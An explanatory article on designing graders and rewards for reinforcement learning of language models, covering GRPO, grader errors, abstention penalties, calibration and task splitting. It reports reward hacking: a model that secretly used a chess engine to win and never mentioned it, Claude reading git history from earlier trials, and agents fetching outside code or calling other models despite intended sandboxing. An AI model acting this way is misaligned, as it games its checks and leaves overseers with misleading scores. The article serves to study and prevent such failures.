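# Evaluation design for reinforcement learning: measuring success when a language model is trained to a task

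## How scoring drives reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores for its own attempts. In supervised training, a language model sees a question with an answer somebody has written, and training makes that answer more likely. In reinforcement learning, nobody has to write the answer. The model writes several, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. Developers apply the method after a model has learned to predict text from an enormous body of writing, and use it to improve mathematics, programming, instruction following and the work of agents, which are systems that act through tools over many steps.

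Scoring measures how well the model is doing and also determines what the model becomes. An exam marker who favors long essays will rank a class slightly wrong, but if the same marker scores a training run, the model will learn to write long essays.

The policy is the model being trained. A rollout is one attempt at one task, from the prompt to the final answer or final state. The grader assigns each rollout a number, called its reward. The grader can be a program that compares answers, a set of software tests, another model or a person. Many papers call the grader a "verifier".

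### One training step

In each training step, the policy produces rollouts for a batch of tasks, the grader scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights to make higher-scoring text more probable. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) examines each part of this loop. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a run of 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question, for a total of 512 scored answers per step. The grader compared final answers with known ones or ran programs against test cases, and it gave a second reward for following the required format. Over the run, the policy's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

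To turn rewards into weight changes, DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard method trains a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it and compares rollouts of the same task with one another. Each rollout gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

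The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean. A positive advantage raises the probability of the rollout's text, and a negative one lowers it.

Take eight rollouts of one task, with reward 1 for two of them and 0 for the other six. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each rewarded rollout gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each of the others gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, as they always do. Other splits give other values:

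| Rewarded rollouts, of 8 | Advantage if rewarded | Advantage if not | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

When the grader gives one score per rollout, every token (a word or piece of a word) in that rollout gets the same advantage. Training therefore makes every step of a sound chain of reasoning less likely if it ends in an arithmetic slip, and it makes a lucky guess more likely. The full GRPO formula also limits how far one update can move a token's probability and usually adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, but neither part distinguishes deserved rewards from undeserved ones.

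So a grading mistake directly affects the weight updates. Suppose that three of the eight rollouts were correct, but one gave its answer as 0.5 where the answer key has 1/2, and the grader compares the two as strings. That rollout gets an advantage of −0.58, the same as the five wrong ones. With correct grading it would have got +1.29. The opposite mistake can have a larger effect. If all eight rollouts are wrong and the grader accepts one of them, that one gets +2.65, the largest advantage possible in a group of eight. Gupta and Joshi (2026) write in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts.

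### Groups without variation

When all eight rollouts get the same reward, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The task then contributes nothing to the update, whether the policy solved it every time or never. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves more generally that, for right-or-wrong rewards, a task's contribution to the update is the contrast between its rewarded and unrewarded rollouts, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The last column of the table therefore also measures how strongly each group contributes to the update, with an even split contributing most.

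The chance that every rollout in a group gets the same reward depends on the pass rate, the share of the policy's rollouts on that task that earn the reward. With pass rate p and G independent rollouts, the probability is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For eight rollouts, that is under 1% at a pass rate of 50% and 66% at a pass rate of 5%. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with published pass rates for one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, over 64 rollouts. In groups of eight, 44% of the problems would give no signal. Groups of 64 would reduce that to 17% but require eight times as many rollouts. About 11% of the problems had recorded pass rates of exactly 0 or 1, and a larger group would not help with those. Hard tasks need more rollouts even when they do give a signal. To get 95% of the update that a very large group would give, a task with a 50% pass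 rate needs 11 rollouts and a task with a 5% pass rate needs 69.

The waste also grows during training, because the policy learns to solve more tasks and their groups become uniformly correct. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, samples extra tasks and discards every group that is all right or all wrong until the batch is full. Adding this filter to the team's other changes raised the score on AIME 2024 from 42 to 50. The filter requires extra rollouts, but the team reported reaching the same performance sooner with it. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) accepts the gain in accuracy but disputes the efficiency. It finds that on tasks with a pass rate below one half, the filter strengthens the push away from wrong answers more than the push towards the rare right ones. Both can be true, because the DAPO result is an average over a whole run and the objection concerns the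 hardest tasks in it.

An all-or-nothing reward may fail to teach a behaviour that the policy almost never produces. Clay and colleagues rewarded models for writing out one particular film quotation. A model that produced it about 3.5% of the time at the start plateaued for 40 steps and then learned it, while a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never did. Because the models also differ in size, these results do not establish a minimum starting rate, but a lower rate does leave fewer successes to learn from. A group of eight attempts contains at least one success 25% of the time at the higher rate and 4% of the time at the lower. In the same study, partial credit that rose as the text came closer to the target could teach behaviours that the model had almost no chance of producing at first. The choice between all-or-nothing and graded scoring therefore affects what a policy can learn,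 regardless of which is more accurate.

### The reward and the aim

Graders make two kinds of error. They reward some bad rollouts (false positives) and reject some good ones (false negatives). The false positive rate is the share of bad rollouts that the grader rewards, and the false negative rate is the share of good rollouts that it rejects. The difference in denominators matters when good rollouts are scarce. Suppose 100 of 1,000 rollouts are good, and the grader has a 10% false negative rate and a 5% false positive rate. It rewards 90 good rollouts and 45 bad ones, so a third of the rollouts that training reinforces are bad, even though both error rates seem low. Whether the policy can learn to produce those bad rollouts matters even more than how many there are.

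Both definitions assume there is a true verdict to compare with. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) represent it as the verdict of a hypothetical perfect grader. They note that this grader is often too expensive to run or impossible to build, so in practice training uses a cheaper one. For example, the user wants a program that works on every input, but a test suite covers only the inputs its author thought of.

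The true verdict also depends on what the designer wants. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a correct final answer reached through faulty reasoning. Rewarding it is a false positive if the aim is sound reasoning, but not if the aim is only correct answers. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) makes a similar point about tasks with answers that a program can check. The program determines whether an answer is correct, but the designer still has to decide whether length, style or consistency should count, and how much.

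DeepSeek ran into this gap in the run described above. The reward covered correct answers and layout but not readability. Although the grading worked as intended, the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote text that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning. For the next model, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language and accepted a slight loss of performance.

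Any reward is a stand-in for the aim of training. It must be quick and easy to compute, many thousands of times, from what rollouts produce, but the aim includes things that are slow to check and things that nobody thought to write down. Training optimizes the reward. Where the reward differs from the aim, the policy can raise its reward without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking.

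### Three uses of measurement

A training project produces scores for three different purposes, and mixing them up can easily lead people to overstate a result. Training uses the reward to update the model's weights. People use a development score, from tasks kept out of training, to choose settings, the data mix, and which checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) to keep. A held-out score, from tasks not used in training or in those choices, supports claims about how good the final model is.

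Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, separated training rewards, checkpoint selection and tests of generalisation unusually clearly. They rewarded the policy on about 30,000 training prompts in mathematics and precise instruction following. Every 40 to 100 steps, they scored checkpoints on a development suite, and they used those scores to choose among them. Some runs of the small model reached 89.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but tended to do worse elsewhere, and the version they released scored 87.6%. To test generalisation, they used a separate suite of different benchmarks, whose scores they did not look at while developing the models. This suite covered every skill they had targeted except safety.

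The separation matters because a score used to choose a checkpoint tends to overstate how good that checkpoint is. If one of twenty checkpoints scores highest on a development set, some of its lead is probably luck, and its score includes that luck. Most of the benchmark results in Tülu 3's main comparison tables come from the development suite, so they somewhat overstate how well the models would do on new tasks.

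Fresh tasks do not protect against a faulty grader, however. OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service, which the company is winding down, reports the average reward on each training batch and on a separate validation set, and keeps the three checkpoints with the highest validation reward. But the same grader produces both numbers, so a policy that has learned to trick it will look good on validation tasks too. OpenAI's guide to the service therefore warns users to inspect the model's behaviour before deploying it. The grader that supplies the reward is called the training grader. Catching a policy that tricks it takes a reference grader, a more trusted one that never supplies the reward.

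### From human preferences to rubrics

The source of the reward has changed over time. In traditional reinforcement learning, the environment supplied it, such as the score in a game. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) replaced that score with the output of a reward model, which learned to predict what people would prefer from their choices between pairs of short clips of behaviour. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) made this the standard method for language models. Tülu 3 then replaced the reward model with a program that gave 10 points for a verifiably correct response and nothing otherwise. Tülu 3 named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and DeepSeek-R1 popularized it in 2025. For tasks that no program can check, *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) and later work used rubrics, which are lists of criteria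 such as "essential" facts and common "pitfalls". In the usual scheme, described in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026), a model scores the response on each criterion and the reward is the weighted sum of those scores.

Newer sources of reward have not replaced the older ones. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it found them prone to reward hacking in long runs, but it still used them for helpfulness and safety. It limited those preference rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of training, because more steps led to hacking there too.

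Whichever source a designer picks, the work is a cycle. The designer defines success, collects tasks that call for it, and sets some of them aside. Next, the designer chooses or writes a grader and checks its verdicts against careful human judgement before any training begins. After training, the designer inspects what the policy produces, especially the rollouts with high rewards, then revises the criteria, the tasks or the grader and repeats the process. A team in a hurry will want to skip the check before training, but without it they may discover only after a full run that the grader did not accept 0.5 as equal to 1/2.

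## Deciding what counts as success and how to score it

Before anyone can write a grader, somebody has to decide details of the task such as whether 0.5 counts as 1/2. Most aims leave dozens of such decisions open. For example, "Handle refund requests well" does not specify whether an agent may refund a customer who has lost the receipt, or whether a polite refusal counts as success. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide to testing agents, points out that two engineers can read the same specification and reach different conclusions about edge cases. Writing test cases forces the engineers to settle on one interpretation.

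### Tests of a good definition

Anthropic's main test of a task is whether two experts in the subject, working separately, would give the same verdict on the same attempt. They should also be able to pass the task themselves. "The agent treated the customer fairly" would probably fail this test, while "The database shows a refund of at most $100, and the agent checked the customer's identity first" would probably pass. Checking takes little effort. Two people get the task and a dozen rollouts, mark them separately, and then discuss every disagreement. Agreement is not enough, though, because two experts can agree perfectly on a criterion that measures the wrong thing.

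The task description should also state everything the grader checks. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, found an omission of this kind. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the tests check only one location, an agent can do the work and still fail. A policy trained on many such tasks may learn the test author's file-naming habits, which aren't useful elsewhere. The description doesn't have to reveal the answer or the tests.

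Anthropic's third piece of advice is to grade the result rather than the steps the agent took to reach it. An agent can write that it has booked a flight, but the result is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Anthropic found that checking for an exact sequence of tool calls made tests brittle, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee. When a step is part of the aim, as with the identity check before a refund, the task description should state it as a requirement.

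Grading the result does not help if the designer has imagined only one good result. On a flight-booking problem in τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the evaluation as written, although Anthropic judges that its solution was better for the user. An airline might well disagree, so the designer has to choose what the model should aim for. If the aim is to serve the customer within the letter of the policy, the failing grade was a false negative, and training on it would discourage useful ingenuity. If the aim includes respecting the policy's purpose, rewarding the solution would teach the model to look for loopholes.

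Even when success is clearly defined for each task, the overall score can mislead if the tasks only cover cases where a behaviour is right. When Anthropic built tests of web search for its Claude chatbot, it included questions that call for a search, such as the weather, and questions the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. A model that searches every time would get a perfect score on the first kind alone, but only 50% on an equal mix of the two. Anthropic still needed many rounds of changes to the prompts and the tests to get the balance right. Tests of refusing requests, asking for clarification and saying "I don't know" also need both cases where the behaviour is right and cases where it is wrong.

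### A chess game and the meaning of "your ability"

Hoang (2026), in the LessWrong post *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, tested how much one vague phrase can matter. The prompt told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that it was being evaluated on "your ability to play chess" and had to beat a strong program, with only a win counting as success. The model could access a chess engine. In this repeat of an earlier experiment, it used the engine in all 20 attempts, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned the engine in its final output.

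Hoang then linked the phrase to a file defining "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The file did not mention engines. The model played five games without using the engine and lost them all. To find a shorter fix, Hoang tried 41 wordings three times each, then tested the five most promising in ten new games each. With each of three very short definitions that mentioned reasoning, the model used the engine in 0 of 10 games. It used the engine in 1 of 10 when "your own reasoning" replaced "your ability" in the prompt itself, and in 3 of 10 with the definition "your own knowledge".

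The test was small, but it shows that the definition changed the model's behaviour in this setting. If the definition had made no difference, a split as clean as 20 of 20 and 0 of 5 would arise by chance about once in 53,000 times. The sample is too small to estimate precisely how often the model would still use the engine. At the usual 95% level, zero out of five is compatible with a true rate as high as 45%, and zero out of ten with 26%. The test also covers only one model and one game. Hoang reasonably concludes that the original result is weaker evidence than it seemed that the model knowingly broke the rules. A commenter, Brendan Long, replied that a user needs to know beforehand that the model will do what was meant and cannot try every phrasing first, which is a fair objection to relying on wording.

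This task would have a worse problem if it were used for training. The grading rule gives 1 for a win however the model gets it, so runs that use the engine would score 1 and nearly all honest runs would score 0. Training would then teach the policy to ignore the definition. To prevent this, the designer has to either remove the engine or make the grader enforce the definition too, by scoring engine use 0.

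### Scoring "I don't know"

The designer must also decide how to score a policy that declines to answer. The usual rule gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else. If the policy has a chance p of being right, answering scores p on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. Even guessing a stranger's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason models keep stating plausible falsehoods. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined scored answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

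The remedy is a penalty for wrong answers. Let a right answer earn 1, "I don't know" earn 0 and a wrong answer cost L. Answering then earns on average

p − L(1 − p)

which is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence t, set L/(1 + L) = t and solve for L:

L = t/(1 − t)

For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A policy that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = +0.2 and should answer. One that is 70% sure expects 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2 and should abstain. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but their own formula gives 3.)

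| Threshold t | Penalty L | Average score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.60 | +0.80 | +0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.20 | +0.60 | +0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | +0.20 | +0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 |

The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's post announcing the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older model is two points ahead on accuracy. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer one −4, both below the 0 that a model would score by never answering.

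Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the question so that the model knows the rule. It is less clear whether models act on it. In their follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), four leading models abstained more on SimpleQA as the stated threshold rose, but all four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 models about penalties of up to 100. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and gave wrong answers more than 10% of the time. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they used different models, instructions and questions (Mohamadi and colleagues used school mathematics, medicine and graduate science). In both, the models were far too confident for high stakes.

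### Training with a penalty

Putting the penalty for wrong answers into the reward changes behaviour much more than putting it into the prompt. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Across four question sets with retrieved documents, 18.8% of its responses were wrong, compared with 47.7% for the same model trained on right-or-wrong scores. It also gave fewer right answers, 44.4% compared with 52.2%.

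Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty for wrong answers. On hard competition mathematics, raising it from 0 to 10 cut a small model's wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, while abstentions rose from almost none to 34%. Right answers fell from nearly 89% to about 63%, so the model lost roughly three right answers for each wrong one it avoided. That trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, but not if the harm and good are equal. A penalty of 1 gave 87.6% right and 6.25% wrong. On logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 20 abstained on every question.

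GRPO makes this collapse more likely. It rescales rewards within each group, so a group with only two kinds of outcome produces the same advantages however far apart the two rewards are. With two abstentions and six wrong answers, the abstentions get +1.73 and the wrong answers −0.58, whether the penalty is 1 or 100. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together.

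Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, describe an "abstention trap" that can arise when a model scores +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Early in training, groups of rollouts that mix wrong answers with abstentions outnumber the other groups that affect abstaining, and each one pushes the policy towards abstaining. Once the policy abstains on everything, all the rollouts in a group get the same reward and learning stops. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama-3.1-8B trained with this reward got 34.9% right and 11.5% wrong, against 56.3% and 43.7% with right-or-wrong scoring. KARL's alternative rewards abstaining only when every rollout in the group has failed to find the answer, and mixes in ordinary scoring during a first stage. It reached 42.7% right and 16.7% wrong.

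By the +1/0/−1 rule itself, the simple penalty still beat right-or-wrong scoring, 23.4 points to 12.6, and the new method did modestly better, at 26.0. But the new method counts a question as answerable if any answer in the group is right, and it then penalizes abstaining as much as an error, so guessing is again the best choice.

A single policy that follows whatever threshold the user states would be more useful than a separate policy for each penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one, but it responded only weakly to the stated penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that one reason is that the size of the rewards does little to distinguish one threshold from another. With changes to the reward and the schedule of thresholds, it reports training a single model that behaves differently at different stated thresholds.

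### Rewarding accurate confidence

The policy can also give an answer together with a probability that it is right, and leave the user to decide when to trust it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train with

reward = z − (q − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, an old measure of forecasts. If the true chance of being right is p, the average reward is highest when q = p, and it then equals p². A policy that is right 70% of the time earns 0.49 by saying 0.7, but only 0.40 by claiming certainty. Since p² rises with p, the policy also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

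Both terms are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a policy could write a deliberately wrong answer, state a confidence of 0 and get a perfect score. Replacing the Brier term with the logarithmic score, another standard measure of forecasts, causes the same problem. An honest answer with a 20% chance of being right would earn −0.30 on average, less than the 0 that a deliberately wrong answer would earn.

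This reward can be derived from the penalty rule. Multiplying the penalty rule by 1 − t gives a right answer a score of 1 − t and a wrong one a score of −t. If the policy answers whenever its stated confidence q exceeds t, the average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is q − q²/2 for a right answer and −q²/2 for a wrong one, exactly half of Damani and colleagues' reward. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a Brier-like reward this way, and notes that a designer can give more weight to the thresholds that matter in use.

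Damani and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right. On HotpotQA, where questions require combining several documents, calibration error was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 after training with their reward. Accuracy was 63.0% and 62.1%, respectively. On six other datasets, their reward reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still large.

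In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, one of two later papers that raise objections, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove that while a model is overconfident, the update that improves accuracy conflicts with the update that improves calibration. This is compatible with Damani and colleagues' result, which describes the best possible policy, not how training reaches it. Ma and colleagues reward the answer tokens for correctness and the confidence tokens for calibration. On five mathematics benchmarks, their method matched the accuracy of ordinary GRPO and beat the combined reward by 4.3%.

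A more serious problem, which Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) raise in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, is that a policy that is right 60% of the time can say "60%" after every answer and have no calibration error, yet give the user no help in deciding which answers to trust. When they trained Qwen3-8B with the combined reward, calibration error fell, but the model got no better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Before training, it had stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, so training had few low-confidence responses to reinforce. Damani and colleagues started from a different model and did see its confidence become better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so the failure is not universal. Wang and colleagues' remedy is supervised training on a wide spread of confidence values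 before reinforcement learning. Either way, a designer should measure both calibration error and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Combining several criteria

Most tasks have more than one criterion. Anthropic lists three ways to combine them: a weighted total that must reach a threshold, a requirement that every check pass, and a hybrid of the two. The weighted total can also be used directly as the reward.

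Suppose a grader gives 4 points for a correct answer and 2 each for clear structure, a polite tone and cited sources. A wrong response with all three of those other features scores 6, while a correct response with none of them scores 4.

| Scoring rule | Wrong but polished | Right but plain |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 6 | 4 |
| Weighted sum, with a correct answer required | 0 | 4 |
| All or nothing | 0 | 0 |

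With the weighted sum, GRPO would make the wrong answer more likely and the right one less likely. Making correctness the required condition would reverse that. With all-or-nothing scoring, the model would learn nothing from this pair.

Giving correctness 7 points out of 10 would also rank the two correctly. But on a hard task where all eight rollouts are wrong, the most polished ones would still get positive advantages, and the policy would learn to polish its wrong answers. With a required condition, all eight score 0 and the group has no effect. However, the policy then learns nothing from tasks on which it never meets the condition, and a rollout loses its whole score if the grader wrongly fails it on the required item. Required conditions therefore suit items that matter most and that the grader judges reliably.

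Partial credit gives the policy something to learn from before it can finish a task. Anthropic recommends it for tasks with several components. For example, a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund has done better than one that fails immediately. But partial credit can also reward things that were easy or already done. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, accepts a fix only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. If it instead scored fixes by the share of tests passed, doing nothing would score 97% in a project where 97 tests already pass and 3 fail. A patch that repaired two of the three faults but broke four other things would score 95%, so the policy would learn to leave the code alone. A better partial score would count only the three failing tests and require that the other 97 still pass.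 The final results should still report the share of tasks completed, since that is what the user wants.

### Length penalties

Designers penalise length because long outputs are expensive to generate and tedious to read. It is worth calculating how much accuracy a per-token penalty trades for brevity. Suppose a policy gets 80% of problems right with 8,000 tokens of reasoning and 50% right with 1,000. If a correct answer earns 1 and the penalty is c per thousand tokens, the average rewards are 0.8 − 8c and 0.5 − c. When c is above about 0.043, the shorter reasoning earns more despite being much less accurate.

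A hard limit avoids that trade for responses that stay within it. Anthropic's sample support task allows ten turns, and Mohamadi and colleagues allowed 4,096 tokens in their logic puzzles. They penalized going over the limit half as much as a wrong answer. Without that penalty, a policy could have escaped the penalty for errors by generating text until it reached the limit, without abstaining. A limit can also be gradual. The DAPO recipe applies no length penalty up to 16,384 tokens and then increases the penalty over the next 4,096.

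With GRPO, even a tiny length penalty can have a large effect. Suppose all eight rollouts are wrong, four of them 1,000 tokens long and four 1,100, and the penalty is 0.01 per thousand tokens. The rewards differ by only 0.001, but after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the shorter rollouts get +1 and the longer ones −1. The policy would learn to stop sooner on the hardest tasks. Applying the penalty only to correct answers prevents this. It still shortens answers on tasks that the policy always solves, where shortening does the least harm.

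## Collecting tasks, splitting them and deciding how many are enough

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and has seen teams delay because they thought they needed hundreds. Good sources are the bug tracker, the support queue and the checks that developers already run by hand before each release. The designer can start with the failures that affect users most. For example, a ticket from a customer who lost a receipt becomes a task once someone records the message, the state of the account that day and the right outcome. Customers rarely write in about refunds that went smoothly, so the designer also needs to add ordinary requests to notice if training makes the model worse at handling them.

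Each task needs a reference solution, meaning a worked answer that passes the grader. It proves that the task is solvable and that the grader accepts at least one good answer. An equally easy check is to run the grader on an attempt that does nothing and confirm that the attempt fails. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, had to drop two tasks from one benchmark because an empty answer passed, and four from another because the reference solution failed on their system. Neither check shows that the grader accepts other correct solutions.

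### From dozens of tasks to thousands

Training takes more tasks than a first evaluation does. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 512 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of software repairs. Each of the 80 training steps ran eight rollouts on each of 16 tasks, so each task came up two or three times and the run produced 10,240 rollouts.

Few teams have that many real failures to draw on, so some generate tasks automatically. *POSEIDON* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from public repositories of scientific code. A language model gathers the files that make up one complete analysis and rewrites them as a single program. If the program runs, the model turns it into four kinds of task: repeating the whole analysis, carrying out one part of it, filling in a missing function and correcting an inserted error. The original program supplies the reference answer. A second model checks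 every task and returns faulty ones for up to three rounds of revision. Of the tasks that failed the first check, 49% passed after revision.

The method produced 97,659 tasks from 7,110 repositories. Three researchers reviewed a random sample of 600 and unanimously approved 95.5% of them. If that rate holds throughout, the collection contains about 4,400 tasks that at least one reviewer would reject. The tasks also reflect what scientists have published, which may differ from what users will ask for.

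A training set should cover a range of difficulty, but the policy should solve most tasks some of the time and not always, since GRPO learns nothing from a group with uniform rewards. A model assigned each POSEIDON task a difficulty from 1 to 4, based on the knowledge and depth of analysis it requires. In the SWE-Gym study, the base model attempted each task eight times. The researchers left out tasks that it always solved and limited those it never solved to 15% of the training set, down from 54% of the pool. Measuring difficulty this way is better than having a model judge it, because difficulty depends on the policy. Eight attempts give only a rough estimate, though, because a policy that solves a task 10% of the time has a 43% chance of failing all eight.

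Retrying only the tasks a model fails reduces the number of attempts needed to measure difficulty. In *ScienceIDE*, a system that turns scientific software into tasks for agents, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a reference model try each task once and retry only the failures, up to three attempts in total per task. This took 2,722 attempts instead of 4,845. However, a lucky first success can make a task look easy even if the model doesn't solve it reliably, and they haven't measured how often that happens.

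Tasks that the policy always solves are still useful for measurement. Anthropic keeps them in a separate regression suite, where the pass rate should stay near 100% and a drop means something has broken.

### Splitting by source

The designer must then divide the tasks into training, development and held-out sets. When many tasks come from the same source, they should all go in the same set. In POSEIDON the source is a repository, and each has about 14 tasks. If these were split at random, the policy might train on repeating an analysis and then face a held-out task about correcting an error in the same analysis. For other kinds of task, the source might be a textbook, a customer or a template.

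The right source to hold out depends on the claim. Geng and colleagues trained a small model to repair LAPS, a program that simulates plasma. Their 99 repair tasks covered only three simulation cases. On 14 held-out tasks, the average reward rose from 0.357 to 0.857, so the model had become better at repairing new defects in LAPS, at least when the prompt named the file and line. This would be the right test for an agent that maintains LAPS, but, as the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't show that the model can repair unfamiliar software.

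The SWE-Gym study is a good model for testing that broader claim:

| Set | Tasks | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 512 from SWE-Gym | Supplying the reward |
| Development | 100 from SWE-bench Verified | Choosing a checkpoint, with four attempts per task every ten steps |
| Held-out 1 | 397 others from SWE-bench Verified | Final result, with four attempts per task |
| Held-out 2 | 638 from SWE-bench Pro, version 2 | Final result, with two attempts per task |

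Neither held-out benchmark shares a code repository with the training tasks. The team fixed the development set before any training run and gave extra weight to tasks that the base model solved about half the time. Those tasks help distinguish checkpoints, but the extra weight makes the development score a poor estimate of performance on the whole benchmark.

One weakness of the split is that the development set and the first held-out set come from the same benchmark, so a checkpoint that happens to suit its repositories may do well on both. SWE-bench Pro is a more independent test because it also uses different programming languages, agent software and limits on the agent's work. Any held-out set becomes less independent each time someone uses its score to make a decision.

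### Leaks between attempts and from outside

Splitting tasks carefully doesn't help if the policy can look up the answers. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history (the record of code changes) from earlier trials. Every attempt should therefore start from a clean copy of the environment. Shared resources can also lower scores, for instance when several attempts run out of memory together. A shared folder would be particularly harmful in GRPO, because one rollout could copy another's work and earn the same reward.

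The answer to a coding task can leak through the project's history too. The task starts from the code before a fix, but a full copy of the history also contains the fix. In the SWE-Gym study, Zhang and colleagues cut off each history at the task's starting point.

Outside access is harder to control. Geng and colleagues specified in their task files that the containers, the sealed environments in which agents work, would have no network access. When they later inspected 5,314 attempts, they found 455 commands directed at the original public code. They confirmed that 21 fetches had succeeded, 13 of them in attempts that the grader scored as solved. Nineteen setup scripts had switched the network setting to public, so the containers did not run as the task files specified.

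Thirteen successes barely change an average over 5,314 attempts, but in training they would have earned rewards, and the policy could have learned to fetch answers more often.

Models still got outside help after the container was sealed. Gemini received material through its provider's web tools, which run outside the container, on 71 of 85 tasks. In one attempt it retrieved an exact copy of a 22,180-character source file. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a key to a service that offers many models, and it called other models on 20 tasks, 13 of which it solved. After the team blocked those calls and repeated the attempts, its score fell from 36.5% to 29.4%. A designer should test the isolation from inside a running container by trying to fetch a page and call another model, and should search the logs of successful rollouts for outside addresses.

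### Contamination

A policy may also have been trained on the answers before the project began, because the web text that language models first learn from can include benchmark problems and their solutions. This problem is called contamination.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models had memorized MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by showing them the first 60% of each problem and asking for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, reproduced the remaining text exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The Qwen model also answered 53.6% of the problems correctly from the incomplete text. On LiveMathBench, a set released after the model, it reproduced the missing text for none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

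The comparisons with another model and a newer benchmark are essential because some endings are easy to guess. Given 80% of each problem, even Llama completed 17.8% of the problems in MATH-500.

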